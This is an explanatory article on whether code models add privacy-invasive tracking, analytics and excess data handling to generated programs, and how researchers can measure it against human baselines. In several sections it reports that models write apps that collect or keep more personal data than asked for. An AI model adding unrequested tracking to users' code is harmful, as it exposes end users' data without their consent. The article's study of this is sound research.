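# Whether code models reproduce privacy-invasive telemetry and tracking patterns from their training data

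## What is tracking code, and how common is it in public code?

Code models are language models that write or edit program code. They learn from a training corpus, a very large collection of code and text, and much of the code in it comes from public repositories on sites such as GitHub. Much software collects data about the people who use it, such as which pages they open, what phone they carry and where they are. Some of that software is public, so some data-collection code is in the training corpus. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether models add the same kinds of data collection to new programs when developers did not ask for it. Coding agents have made the question more practical. These are code models that can also read files, run commands and change a whole project, and developers may never read their output closely.

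If models pick up tracking practices from public code, it matters how common those practices are there. The figures for live websites and app-store apps are reliable and high. There are only a few rough estimates for open-source code, and they are much lower. There is no known count of tracking code in training corpora.

### Telemetry, analytics and trackers

Telemetry is data that software sends back automatically about its use, its errors or the device it runs on. Google's Chrome browser sends some. When a web page uses a browser feature that Google wants to follow, Chrome notes this in a telemetry report, and Google publishes daily totals for each feature. *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (2026) draws on those totals, which cover only users with telemetry turned on. (Coding assistants send telemetry too, such as the GitHub Copilot records of prompts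 and accepted lines behind *Harnessing the Potential of Gen-AI Coding Assistants in Public Sector Software Development* (2024), but what an assistant collects about its own users is a different question from what it writes into their programs.)

Analytics is recording what users do in an app or on a site to study their behaviour. A tracker is code, usually from a third party, that records a person's activity and can link it across visits, sites or apps. The two overlap a great deal. For example, a shop owner might use Google Analytics to see which pages sell, and most catalogues of trackers list it too.

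Here is a simplified analytics tag of the kind that site owners paste into the top of every page:

```html
<script src="//stats.example/tag.js"></script>
<script>
  stats("account", "SITE-4821");
  stats("send", "page_view");
</script>
```

The first line makes the visitor's browser download a program from another company's server. The lines below it supply the site owner's account number and report that someone has opened the page. The step that matters most for privacy happens inside the downloaded program, so it is not visible here. Typically, that program stores a random value in a cookie on the visitor's device and sends the value with every report. This value is a persistent identifier because it stays the same, which lets the company link its records about one person.

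An app can do something similar with no analytics company involved. In these lines, a weather app for Android requests a forecast:

```kotlin
val deviceId = Settings.Secure.getString(
    contentResolver, Settings.Secure.ANDROID_ID)
weatherApi.post("/forecast",
    mapOf("city" to city, "device_id" to deviceId))
```

A weather app needs to send only the city name to get a forecast for Leeds. If it also sends the device ID, which normally stays the same until the owner resets the phone, whoever runs the server can list every city looked up on that phone and make a fair guess at where its owner lives and when they travel. A catalogue of trackers would not catch this, because the data goes to the app's own endpoint (the network address where a program sends data or requests), and a developer skimming the code might not notice it either.

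Most mobile developers add analytics to their apps with a software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code from another company. *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies* (2026), which covers 99,722 apps and 246 SDKs, lists advertising, analytics, authentication, crash reporting and location services as typical uses. Developers who add an SDK also adopt its data practices, often without having seen them. *Assessing Privacy Compliance of Android Third-Party SDKs* (Meng, Yan and colleagues, 2024) traced private data through 158 widely used SDKs and identified 338 instances in which an SDK sent such data out. More than 30% of the SDKs had no privacy policy, and 37% of those with one over-collected user data. A code model that adds an SDK with one line in a build file can therefore affect users' privacy more than it does with all the other code it writes.

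### When data collection is harmless and when it is invasive

Whether code counts as tracking depends mostly on whether the program needs the data it collects, whether the user agreed, where the data goes, and whether anyone can link it to one person over time.

Of these considerations, need is the most clearly defined in law. Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the principle of data minimisation, which requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* adds that an organisation must have explicitly settled that purpose by the time it collects the data. The weather app's device ID fails this test even if nobody misuses it. An online shop's session cookie passes, because the shop needs some way to recognise the same browser from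 one page to the next to keep items in the basket. Both are identifiers, so searching source code for identifiers alone would return a lot of harmless code.

Whether code counts as tracking can depend on whether the user agreed to it. F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, puts warning labels on apps with features that users may not want. According to F-Droid's *Anti Features* page, an app that sends crash reports without the user's knowledge or permission can get the "Tracking" label. The same reports don't count as tracking if the app asks first and leaves them off by default. F-Droid applies the rule even to an app that checks for updates without asking, which is a stricter standard than most developers would use.

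Where the data is sent and how easily it can be linked to other data tend to be related. A page counter that runs on the site's own server and uses no identifier gives the owner a visit count and very little information about any visitor. If the count is made through a company whose code runs on a large share of websites, that company can compare the data it receives from different sites. People will still disagree about ordinary cases, such as Google Analytics on a small shop's site behind a consent banner, so the figures below are best read as counts of a practice, not of harm.

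### How a code model learns a habit

A code model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in code from its training corpus. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more likely. This lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2023) write in *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* that models learn the structure and syntax of programming languages this way, but that the corpus may also contain biases and badly written, buggy or insecure code because nobody has cleaned the scraped code by hand.

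Predicting code does not require a model to distinguish what a program needs from what programs usually contain. Suppose 30% of the files in the corpus that begin like a shop's home page go on to load an analytics script. The average of −log *p* is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 0.3, and a well-trained model will come close to it. If the operator samples at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, about 30% of generated shop pages will load the script. If the operator always takes the most likely continuation, none of them will, though all of them would if the corpus share were 60%.

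The inclusion rate is the share of generated programs that contain a given data practice, and the base rate is how often that practice occurs in comparable code written by people. As the shop example shows, the two can differ widely even when the corpus is the only cause of the practice in generated code. The base rate has to come from comparable code because a model writing a shop page draws on what followed similar openings in the corpus, and the share of analytics code in the whole corpus is a poor measure of that.

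After this stage, people or other models compare several answers to the same request, and companies train the model further to make the preferred kind more likely. For code, companies also reward answers that pass automated tests. This training could make the model more or less likely to add tracking code. Raters who like a finished-looking website may reward the analytics tag along with everything else on the page, while raters who like short code may mark the tag down. The tests will mostly have no effect on this, since a tracker seldom breaks anything.

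Such a habit differs from memorisation, which is a model's ability to output a passage of its training data word for word or nearly so. Al-Kaswan and Izadi warn that code models often do this, and that the passages can include private material such as credentials. If a model wrote the analytics tag above with the account number SITE-4821, and that number belonged to a real shop whose code was in the corpus, the model would have memorised a passage, and the shop's statistics would include the new site's visitors. If the model instead used a placeholder for the account number and fitted the tag to a page unlike any in the corpus, it would have learned a habit.

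Researchers can show that a model has copied a passage by searching the corpus, but to show that it has a habit, they have to compare rates or change the training data and see what happens. Standard tags make copying and habit somewhat harder to tell apart. Analytics companies give every customer the same few lines, so a word-for-word match may only mean that the tag appears in the corpus thousands of times.

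### Live websites and apps

Tracking is normal on the live web. The *Privacy* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac, a yearly survey of how websites work, reports at least one third-party tracker on 75% of desktop pages and 74% of mobile pages. On desktop, 55% of pages had at least two and 39% had at least three. Google Analytics was on 53% of pages, and Facebook Pixel, Meta's tool for measuring and targeting advertisements, was on 16%. The next most common were Google's Site Kit and AdSense, at about 6% each, and two Microsoft tools, at about 4% each.

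Browser fingerprinting identifies a visitor from a combination of details such as fonts, language and hardware instead of a stored value. It is rarer still, and the most popular library, FingerprintJS, was on 0.59% of mobile sites. A model that added trackers at the same rates as live websites would therefore add Google Analytics often, Facebook Pixel occasionally, and fingerprinting almost never.

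The method behind the 75% is fairly conservative. HTTP Archive's crawler loads each page and records the domains it contacts, which the chapter matches against WhoTracks.Me, a public catalogue of trackers. The chapter counts each domain once per page, regardless of the number of requests, and includes only the catalogue's categories for advertising, adult advertising, site analytics and social media. The crawler runs from the United States, and *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* notes that it clicks on nothing, including consent banners. It therefore misses trackers that wait for consent, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. The figure is also based on the domains a browser contacted rather than the code a developer wrote.

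Phone apps resemble websites in this respect. *Are iPhones Really Better for Privacy?* (2021) found a median of three tracking libraries per app on both Android and iOS. Google's AdMob, an advertising library, was in 61.7% of the Android apps, and its Firebase library was in 57.6%. Google Play Services was the most common on the study's Android list, at 87.3%, but it also provides essential services, so its presence in an app is weak evidence of tracking.

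### Open-source code

The figures for published source code are much lower. *Logging Practices with Mobile Analytics* (Harty, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) searched 25,611 open-source Java projects for the word "FirebaseAnalytics". The projects came from a 2019 snapshot of GitHub data, with duplicates and inactive projects already removed. The word appeared in 107 of them (0.4%). In 50 of those, the developers had written no logging of their own and received only the measurements that Firebase collects by default. For comparison, the paper cites a figure of over 62% for Android apps in the Google Play store.

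The 0.4% and 62% rates are not directly comparable. The 25,611 projects were Java projects in general, and a server library, for example, has no use for Firebase Analytics. Harty and colleagues do not report how many of the projects were Android apps, so we cannot calculate a comparable rate. Searching the source code for one word would also miss apps whose developers listed the SDK only in a build file.

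Harty and colleagues labelled a random sample of 300 analytics statements from the other 57 projects, which give a better idea of what a model could learn from such code. About 51% recorded events in the app's own field, such as a user downloading a course video, 39% recorded taps, menus and screens, and only 6% recorded failures. Developers mostly used the tool to watch behaviour and hardly at all to fix bugs, for which they used ordinary local logs. They also used it sparingly. The median project had one analytics statement per 1,148 lines of code, while an earlier study of Android apps found one local logging statement per 145 lines. Developers rarely called Firebase directly. They usually called a small class they had written around it, so most analytics statements in these projects do not contain Firebase's name. A model trained on this code would be trained on many generic calls to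 record an event and, elsewhere, one file that sends the events to Google. A researcher who searches for company names will find that file but miss the calls.

getStack, a website that scans popular GitHub repositories for the technologies they use, provides a broader count. The undated list on its *Analytics* page has PostHog in 288 repositories, Vercel Analytics in 190, Google Analytics in 149, Segment in 58 and Mixpanel in 54. According to its *About* page, the scan covers more than 33,000 repositories, each with over 1,000 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) and some activity in the past two years. PostHog was therefore in about 0.9% of them and Google Analytics in fewer than 0.5%. All the tools on the list add up to 805 appearances, so at most about 2.4% of the repositories used any of them.

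This count is probably too low. The scanner checks dependency lists and file and folder names, so it is likely to miss tags pasted straight into a page, which is a common way to install Google Analytics. It also skips repositories whose names mark them as templates, examples, boilerplate or tutorials, and these seem likely to contain a ready-made slot for analytics. PostHog and Vercel Analytics rank ahead of Google here, the reverse of what one would expect from the live web, but this may be because both are usually installed as packages, which the scanner can detect.

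Most repositories are not websites. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (Hora, Montandon and Costa, 2026) listed the files in 10,000 active repositories with at least 100 stars. A third (33.3%) had a package.json, the file that lists a JavaScript project's dependencies, and 23.9% had an index.html, the usual name for a site's front page. If a third of getStack's sample also had a package.json, and all 805 appearances were in those repositories, the share among them would be about 7%. Although this calculation is crude and combines two different samples, it suggests that the mix of software explains some, but not most, of the gap between repositories and the live web.

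Much of the rest is probably that tracking is often added to a site after the code is written. Google Tag Manager is the clearest case. Google's *Get started with Tag Manager* explains that the site owner adds two snippets to each page and then manages the tags through a Google website, with little need to change the code again. Owners can also use it to change analytics and advertising tools in a phone app without rebuilding the app, and a server-side version moves tag code off the site. A page that loads a dozen trackers may therefore have only two snippets and an account number in its repository. This arrangement is common. HTTP Archive found domains from the catalogue's "essential" category, whose example is Google Tag Manager, on 55% of pages.

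Settings have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Packagist's *acorn analytics* page describes a WordPress analytics package that normally reads its tracking IDs from the server's settings. If the IDs are missing, the package does nothing and gives no error. The page also describes how to hard-code the ID in a configuration file instead. When the IDs are in server settings, the public code contains an analytics module but doesn't show whether any live site ever switched it on, so a count based on source code could be too high.

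Open-source projects also have reasons to leave tracking out. F-Droid's *Inclusion Policy* bans proprietary tracking and advertising libraries and analytics tools, including Firebase and Crashlytics. A developer who wants to use such tools elsewhere must give F-Droid a separate build that works without them. Researchers who sample open-source apps from F-Droid will therefore find much less tracking than in other app stores, and may miss it even in apps whose Google Play version has plenty.

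Telemetry in open-source software seems to be relatively mild. *An Empirical Study of Dotfiles Repositories Containing User-Specific Configuration Files* (2025) states that most open-source software with telemetry makes it opt-in and that most users never turn it on. This is a passing remark without measurements to support it, though it is consistent with F-Droid's rules. If this is right, a model that learned telemetry mainly from open-source tools would also have learned the setting that turns it on or off.

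### Training corpora

A training corpus is not a representative sample of GitHub, because its builders remove duplicates and filter for quality. The obvious place to look for tracking code in training data is The Stack, a family of open code corpora. The Stack v2 has over three billion files in more than 600 languages. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) audited it for security vulnerabilities and licensing problems, but I found no comparable audit for trackers, analytics or device identifiers.

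Counting tracking code in public code seems technically feasible. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built tools for counting and searching strings across whole corpora. They ran sixteen kinds of analysis on ten corpora, including the first version of The Stack, which has about 545 million documents. The analyses covered duplicates, toxic language, personal information and leaked benchmark questions, among other things, but not tracking code. Counting the standard Google Analytics lines, or the names of common SDKs, would be a modest extension of the same method, though it would face the problem with wrapper classes that Harty and colleagues ran into.

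*CodeGraph* (Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label about 145 million files from Stack-Edu, a subset of The Stack v2 that a quality filter selected for educational value. Web development was by far the largest field, with 62.1 million files, or 43%, followed by databases with 27.1 million. The labels are approximate. Human annotators accepted 68% of a small sample across all label types, and an automated checker accepted about 88% of a larger one. The labels describe a file's field, algorithms and style, but not what it does with personal data.

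Web code is plentiful in Stack-Edu, so a model trained on it has had many opportunities to encounter analytics code. However, the corpus consists of fourteen programming languages plus Markdown, a documentation format, so it appears to exclude plain HTML pages, where tracking tags are usually pasted. The remaining tags would be in JavaScript, TypeScript or PHP files.

Language models also learn from ordinary web pages, but the high figures for the live web apply only partly to this training data, because corpus builders generally keep the visible text and discard the scripts. This filtering is imperfect. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a large open corpus, counted runs of thirteen tokens in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and found a lot of common HTML among the thousand most frequent runs. These also included standard text from Amazon's affiliate advertising programme, which therefore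 occurred at least 20,000 times. That text is advertising copy, not tracking code, so it is at best a hint that commercial boilerplate gets through.

A count of analytics code across all of The Stack would be less useful than a count among files that resemble what developers ask models to write. If 1% of all files contained analytics code, it could be spread evenly across every kind of file, or it could appear in nearly every root layout of a commercial web app and nowhere else. A model asked for a commercial web app would behave very differently in the two cases. To get the narrower count, someone would first have to sort the files by type, and labels like those of Pennino and colleagues could serve as a starting point.

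## How can excess data collection in generated code be measured?

To find out whether code models add data collection that nobody asked for, researchers have to count it in generated programs and compare the count with a suitable baseline. Most detectors miss much of the data collection they are meant to find, and a poor baseline can make a model that adds unrequested collection about as often as people do appear to add it forty times as often.

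### Three claims that need different tests

A single example is enough to show that generated code can collect excess data, such as a weather app that sends the phone's device ID when the prompt gave no reason to, though a rate is more informative. To test whether models do this more often than people, researchers need to compare the model's inclusion rate with the base rate in software that people wrote for the same purpose. Attributing the behavior to the training corpus requires evidence about the corpus, ideally from models that differ only in their training data.

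Claims about presence, frequency and cause are easy to confuse. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (Liao, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 Android prompts and concluded that the models "inherit and amplify patterns from real-world code", which combines all three.

How often a model adds analytics doesn't show whether it learned to do so from its training data. A model could learn the pattern entirely from that data and still add analytics less often than the owners of live websites do, or it could add more than people do because of later training. Finding a match in public code doesn't establish the cause either. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) used a GitHub search and human reviewers to check private details in generated code. This method can help show that a model memorised those details, but not that it tends to add analytics.

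### Designing the experiment

A sound experiment starts with a set of tasks and a neutral prompt for each. The prompt describes the desired function without mentioning privacy, tracking or business aims. One such prompt is "Build a website for a bakery with a menu, opening hours and a contact form."

The closest template for the rest of the study comes from research on deceptive design, or interfaces that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked four language models for 15 components of an online shop, such as a search panel or a membership form. Each request came in a baseline version, one with nine rules about business aims such as maximising sales, and one with seven rules about usability. They ran every combination six times, producing 1,080 components.

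The business rules and the usability rules were kept similar in length, complexity and jargon, so that a longer prompt alone would not explain a difference. The business rules raised the share of components with a deceptive design by 15.8 percentage points over the baseline, and the usability rules lowered it by 5.8 points. The result of a study with only one kind of prompt would therefore have depended a good deal on the wording.

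Two of the researchers' choices would not suit a study of tracking. Every prompt, including the baseline, asked for a component that closely resembled a real shopping site. Most real sites have trackers, so including one could reasonably count as following the prompt. The researchers also excluded JavaScript, which most trackers depend on, to keep the annotation manageable.

For tracking, the same bakery task could have two extra versions. One would add a feature request that justifies some data collection, such as "the owner wants to see how many people visit each page". Researchers could then check whether the generated code only counts page visits or also gives each visitor a persistent identifier. This version would also test the detector, because if it finds no analytics in programs whose prompts asked for them, its zeros elsewhere are little evidence that those programs contain none.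 The other version would add only a business aim that tracking could serve, such as "the site should bring customers back", without asking for tracking.

Each prompt needs repeated runs because a model's output varies. Chen and colleagues chose six runs because earlier work had found that six capture most types of deceptive design, but estimating a rate for a single prompt takes many more. If a model adds a tracker in 20% of its answers, six runs will contain no tracker about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). With coding agents, every run should also start from the same empty project, since a starter template may already contain analytics.

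Human-written programs for the same tasks take the most effort to obtain. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) reduced that effort for single functions by taking human-written functions from open-source repositories and giving each function's written description to a model. They compared 787,562 pairs of human and model functions in Python, Java and C. Because both functions in a pair do the same job, a difference between them is unlikely to come from the choice of task.

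This approach would need changes to measure data collection. A single function is usually too small to show what an app sends and to whom. The human versions also come from public repositories, so a model may have seen them in training. Paying developers to work from the same prompts as the models would avoid both problems, but few research groups could afford it for hundreds of programs.

A rate per program makes more sense here than a rate per line, because one tracker is enough to follow a user however long the program is. Improta and colleagues found that generated functions had roughly half as many lines as human ones. If one program in ten contained an analytics call in both groups, generated code would have about twice as many calls per line.

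Finally, researchers should write down what data each task needs before anyone looks at the output. For the weather app, the rule might allow sending the city or an approximate location to the forecast service, but exclude device IDs, contacts and a stored history of places. People who decide case by case will disagree, and may become stricter or more lenient once they know which programs a model wrote. The annotators for Chen and colleagues often disagreed at first, even with a published list of deceptive designs. After they tightened the definitions, agreement averaged 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers should ideally resolve such disagreements on practice programs that are excluded from the results.

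### Detecting the practice

**Pattern rules** search code for known strings or structures, such as an SDK's name in a build file, a call that reads the Android device ID, or an address that starts with "http://". They are fast and repeatable, and their matches are easy to check by hand. They miss whatever their writers did not anticipate, such as the wrapper classes that Harty and colleagues found. A match also doesn't show whether the program needs the data.

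**Static data-flow analysis** follows data through a program without running it. Researchers list sources, such as calls that read a location or an identifier, and sinks, such as calls that send data over the network or write it to a log. An analysis tool then builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others, and reports any path by which data from a source could reach a sink. In the weather app, it could connect the line that reads the device ID to the line that sends the forecast request, even if the value changed names several times in between.

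In practice these tools miss many data flows. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Android Taint Analysis* (2026) tested FlowDroid, a widely used tool for Android, on DroidBench, a benchmark of 190 small test cases. FlowDroid's precision, the share of reported flows that were real, was 0.83, but its recall, the share of real flows that it reported, was only 0.42. Language models reached a recall of up to 0.95 on the same benchmark.

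Gaps in the call graph probably explain some of the misses, because Android itself decides when much of an app's code runs. Islam and Guan (2026), in *Where Call Graphs Fall Short*, recorded the sensitive methods that 344 real apps called while running, and then looked for them in FlowDroid's graphs. The median graph contained 41.1% of them. FlowDroid has little chance of following data through a method missing from its graph, but many of these methods play no part in a leak, so 41.1% is not the share of leaks it would find. Liao and colleagues, who combined FlowDroid with checks on API calls and configuration files, estimated precision but not recall, so their counts could be too low.

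FlowDroid also requires a compiled app, so the sample excludes generated code that fails to build. A flow it finds is not necessarily excessive, since a weather app has to send some data to get a forecast. Each flow therefore has to be checked against the task's rule.

**Traffic capture** records what a program sends. Researchers install their own security certificate on a test phone so that a program between the phone and the internet can decrypt the traffic. They then search each request for known values, such as the phone's advertising ID. The results depend heavily on when they record the traffic. For *The TCF doesn’t really A(A)ID*, Morel, Santos and colleagues (2026) refused all data collection in the consent banners of popular Android apps. With the refusal already stored, they watched 550 apps for 40 seconds each, and 66.2% sent the advertising ID. In another test, they reset the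 choices, refused again and watched for 20 seconds, and only 28.2% of 513 apps sent it. Including apps that had sent it while the banner was still on screen raised that figure to 64.3%.

Morel and colleagues searched only for plain values, so they would have missed an ID that an app had hashed or encoded first. Some apps crashed under the test conditions, and others failed to install on an emulator (a simulated phone). Features that nobody opens during the test send nothing, and Islam and Guan point out that logins, missing permissions and delayed tasks all limit what automatic tapping can reach. In generated apps, the model often fills in a placeholder for the account number or server address, so a tracker may send no data during the test even though it would start working as soon as the developer supplied the real value.

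**Lists of tracker domains**, such as the WhoTracks.Me catalogue behind the Web Almanac's figures, match addresses in traffic or source code to known companies. They allow generated sites to be compared with published figures for the live web. They miss new trackers and any data sent to the app's own endpoint, and they can be too coarse. Facebook.com and Google.com were among the five domains that most often received the advertising ID in the study by Morel and colleagues, who did not separate subdomains. In source code, a Google address could belong to an analytics tag, a map or a sign-in button.

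Since these methods miss different things, a good study would use several. It would also have people read a random sample of the programs in which the detectors found nothing, which is the most direct way to estimate recall. This is impractical for large commercial apps, but generated test programs are often short enough.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read a program and a description of its purpose, so in principle it can recognise a wrapper class and judge whether the app needs the data. *GDPR-Bench-Android* (Ran, Zhang and Tang, 2025) tested how well models find privacy violations in source code. The benchmark has 1,951 annotations from 15 open-source repositories. Each annotation links a passage of code to the GDPR article it violates, from a set of 23. Three graduate researchers annotated the code, and an expert in technology and law validated the annotations.

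The benchmark has two tasks. In one, a method ranks the articles most likely to be violated in a line, a module or a whole file, and its score is the share of cases in which its first choice is correct. In the other, it must list every violated article for each of 887 snippets. The score there is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each article and then averages across articles, so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Ran and colleagues tested eight language models, two systems built around a model, and a set of more than 35 pattern rules. These are some of the results:

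| Method | First choice correct, line | First choice correct, file | Macro-F1, snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.6% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.4% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o as an agent with search tools | 50.8% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| Pattern rules | 1.9% | 9.8% | 1.0% |

The models did far better on short passages than on whole files. This is a problem for measuring excess collection, because code elsewhere usually determines whether an app needs some data or asked for consent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

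Even the 61.6% is less impressive than it looks. There are only 887 distinct snippets, and 442 annotations cite Article 6, on the lawful basis for using data, so a judge that always answered "Article 6" could be right on as many as half of the snippets. This comparison is rough because the line scores group the annotations differently. Some of the labels are also debatable. One of the paper's examples cites Article 32, on security, because the code does not document its processing, but Article 30 covers that documentation.

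The benchmark's most serious limitation here is that it contains only violations, so it can't be used to measure a judge's false-alarm rate. Suppose 1% of 1,000 generated programs contain a tracker and a judge wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The judge would report about 50 false cases alongside 10 real ones. The sample is also unusual because Ran and colleagues deliberately included spyware to get clear violations, and one remote-control tool supplied 1,044 of the 1,951 annotations. An unnecessary analytics tag on a bakery website is a subtler case. One system they tested looks up similar examples before answering, and those examples included the benchmark's own labels, so that system's scores are hard to interpret.

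Model judges seem to do better with narrower questions. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model judged whether a reported finding matched a known security flaw and agreed with human annotators on 48 of 50 findings. *AgentCIScope* (2026) used a model to judge whether AI agents had leaked protected information, and the model agreed with people on 92% of 50 tasks. The paper attributes this largely to clear privacy rules and to the judge's citing the leaked content. Both results favour asking "Does this program send a device identifier off the phone, and on which line?" over "Does this program violate the GDPR?"

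High agreement can mislead when the practice is rare. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) re-examined an existing privacy benchmark whose judge had reported a leak in 18.9% of its decisions. If that were the true rate, a judge that always answered "no leak" would agree with human readers 81% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, and would give such a judge a score of zero. On a sample of 120 decisions chosen to limit this problem, the benchmark judge's kappa with each of two human readers was about 0.5, while the readers' kappa with each other was 0.92.

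### Calculating rates

If *k* of *n* generated programs contain a practice, the inclusion rate is *k*/*n*. The amplification ratio is the inclusion rate divided by the base rate. A ratio above 1 means the model includes the practice more often than people do.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A model writes 200 small-business websites from neutral prompts, and 36 of them load Google Analytics. Developers write 200 sites from the same prompts, and 24 of theirs load it.

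- Inclusion rate: 36/200 = 18%
- Base rate: 24/200 = 12%
- Amplification ratio: 18/12 = 1.5

The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a rate *p* is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here gives 12.7% to 23.3%. So the model clearly adds Google Analytics to some sites without being asked. Whether it does so more often than people is unclear, because the interval for the ratio is about 0.93 to 2.4, which includes 1. With four times as many programs in each group and the same rates, the interval would be about 1.2 to 1.9, which would be reasonable evidence of amplification.

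These intervals assume independent programs, but repeated runs of one prompt tend to produce similar programs. Suppose the 200 generated sites came from 50 prompts with four runs each. If the model always did the same thing for a given prompt, the 200 sites would contain no more information than 50, and the interval for the inclusion rate would widen to about 7% to 29%.

Generated code may collect excess data at a low rate even if a test finds no cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* independent programs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is the upper bound at 95% confidence. After 200 programs with no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The fingerprinting library FingerprintJS is on only 0.59% of mobile sites, so it would take more than 500 programs without it to show that a model uses it less often than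 those sites do. A detector that misses some cases raises the bound. With a recall of 0.42, like FlowDroid's on DroidBench, the bound after 200 programs with no detections is about 3.6%.

### Choosing the comparison group

The invented 18% can support almost any conclusion if the comparison is bad enough:

| Comparison group | Base rate for Google Analytics | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Popular GitHub repositories of all kinds (getStack) | about 0.45% | about 40 |
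| Human-written sites for the same prompts (invented) | 12% | 1.5 |
| Live desktop pages (HTTP Archive) | 53% | about 0.34 |

The model appears to add a lot of tracking when its code is compared with the GitHub repositories, because most of them are not websites. It appears to add little when compared with the live pages, because those include tags that their owners added after the code was written.

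Differences in the mix of tasks can hide amplification even when the generated and human samples both consist of websites. Suppose people add analytics to 10% of blogs and 40% of shops, and a model adds it to 20% of blogs and 60% of shops. If the generated sample has 80 blogs and 20 shops, its overall rate is 28%. If the human sample has 20 blogs and 80 shops, its rate is 34%. The ratio of the generated rate to the human rate is then about 0.8, although the model adds analytics more often to both kinds of site.

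Something similar has happened in research on image models. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the gender balance of Stable Diffusion's pictures with that of its training pictures for the same occupations. On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split. But the training captions often stated a person's gender, especially when it was unusual for the job, and the prompts never did. When the researchers used only training captions that resembled the prompts and did not mention gender, the gap fell to 4.35 points. When they used the training captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68. The equivalent step for code would be to leave out of the comparison projects whose descriptions mention analytics when the model's prompts do not.

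The detector can also create a false difference between generated and human code. Suppose 12% of programs in both groups contain analytics, but a pattern rule finds 90% of the cases in generated code and only 60% in human code because people write more wrapper classes. The measured rates would be 10.8% and 7.2%, a ratio of 1.5, even though the true rates are equal.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of their components with human-made shops has a version of this problem. Interface interference (using the layout or look of a page to push users towards a choice) made up 63.2% of the deceptive designs from models and only 5.6% of those on human-made sites. They concluded that models are more likely to steer users visually. The human figures came from *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019), whose crawler analysed only the text on a sample of product pages and could not detect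 tricks that relied on colour or style. About a third of the models' interface interference (226 of 671 cases) used colour to prompt an action. A tracking study would make the same mistake if it read generated code by hand but took its base rate from a crawl that recorded only the domains that live sites contacted.

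## Do models collect or keep more data than an app needs?

The most direct test so far suggests that code models write apps that handle more personal data than they need to. Most of the problems concern how the apps keep data, and very few involve sending it anywhere. Liao and colleagues, who ran the test, first worked out what excess data handling looks like in Android code, then measured it in popular apps, and finally had models write new apps from 30 prompts.

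### What counts as too much data in an Android app

Liao and colleagues started with human-written code. They sampled 1,114 open-source apps from F-Droid, up to 30 from each of its 55 categories, and picked out the code that requests permissions, reads personal data, stores it, logs it or passes it to another company's library. Two researchers labelled the cases separately and then grouped their labels, continuing until they found no new patterns in additional apps. They identified ten practices, each with an acceptable form and a risky one.

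They then built a detector for each practice. The one for unused permissions compares the permissions an app declares with those its calls to Android require, and reports any the app doesn't need. The detectors for sending and logging use FlowDroid to trace personal data to a network request or a log. The backup detector reads the app's settings files, and most of the others search for calls to particular Android functions.

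To measure what human developers do, the researchers took apps with at least ten million downloads from AndroZoo, a research archive of Android apps. They allowed ten minutes for each of 14,237 apps and got results for 9,875. Most of the failures were large apps that timed out, so the results lean towards simpler popular apps.

| Practice | Example of the risky form | Popular apps flagged | Precision, by instance |
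|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring permissions | Declaring access to contacts that the code never uses | 1,952 | 71% |
| Requesting permissions | Asking for location at launch, before any feature needs it | 744 | 76% |
| Reading data | Fetching every field about a contact when the name is enough | 215 | 88% |
| Sending data | Saving a bookmark online with the user's email address still in the link | 846 | 90% |
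| Logging | Writing a login token to the log | 700 | 94% |
| Backup | Leaving backup on with no rules about what it copies | 4,577 | 100% |
| Storing keys | Saving an encryption key in the app's ordinary preferences | 129 (any use) | 100% |
| Biometrics | Storing fingerprint data in the app | 56 (any use) | 100% |
| Encryption | Storing login details as plain text | 134 (any use) | 83% |
| Retention | Keeping cached data forever | 566 (any clean-up) | 87% |

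The precision figures come from up to 30 flagged apps per detector, which two researchers decompiled and checked by hand. The permission detectors did worst because the published tables of which Android function needs which permission are incomplete and out of date. Even a score of 100%, with 30 correct flags out of 30, is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10% by the 3/*n* rule.

In all, the detectors flagged 7,548 apps, or 76.44%. The last four rows of the table count good practice as well as bad, so this figure is not the share of popular apps that break the principle of data minimisation. All 56 apps in the biometrics row left the handling of fingerprints and faces to Android, as Liao and colleagues recommend, and the 566 apps in the retention row were flagged because they contain code that deletes old data.

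Unrestricted backup is by far the largest of the risky categories. The other five add up to 4,457 flagged apps, so at most 45% of the popular apps had any of those five problems. The true share is probably lower because some apps will appear in several rows.

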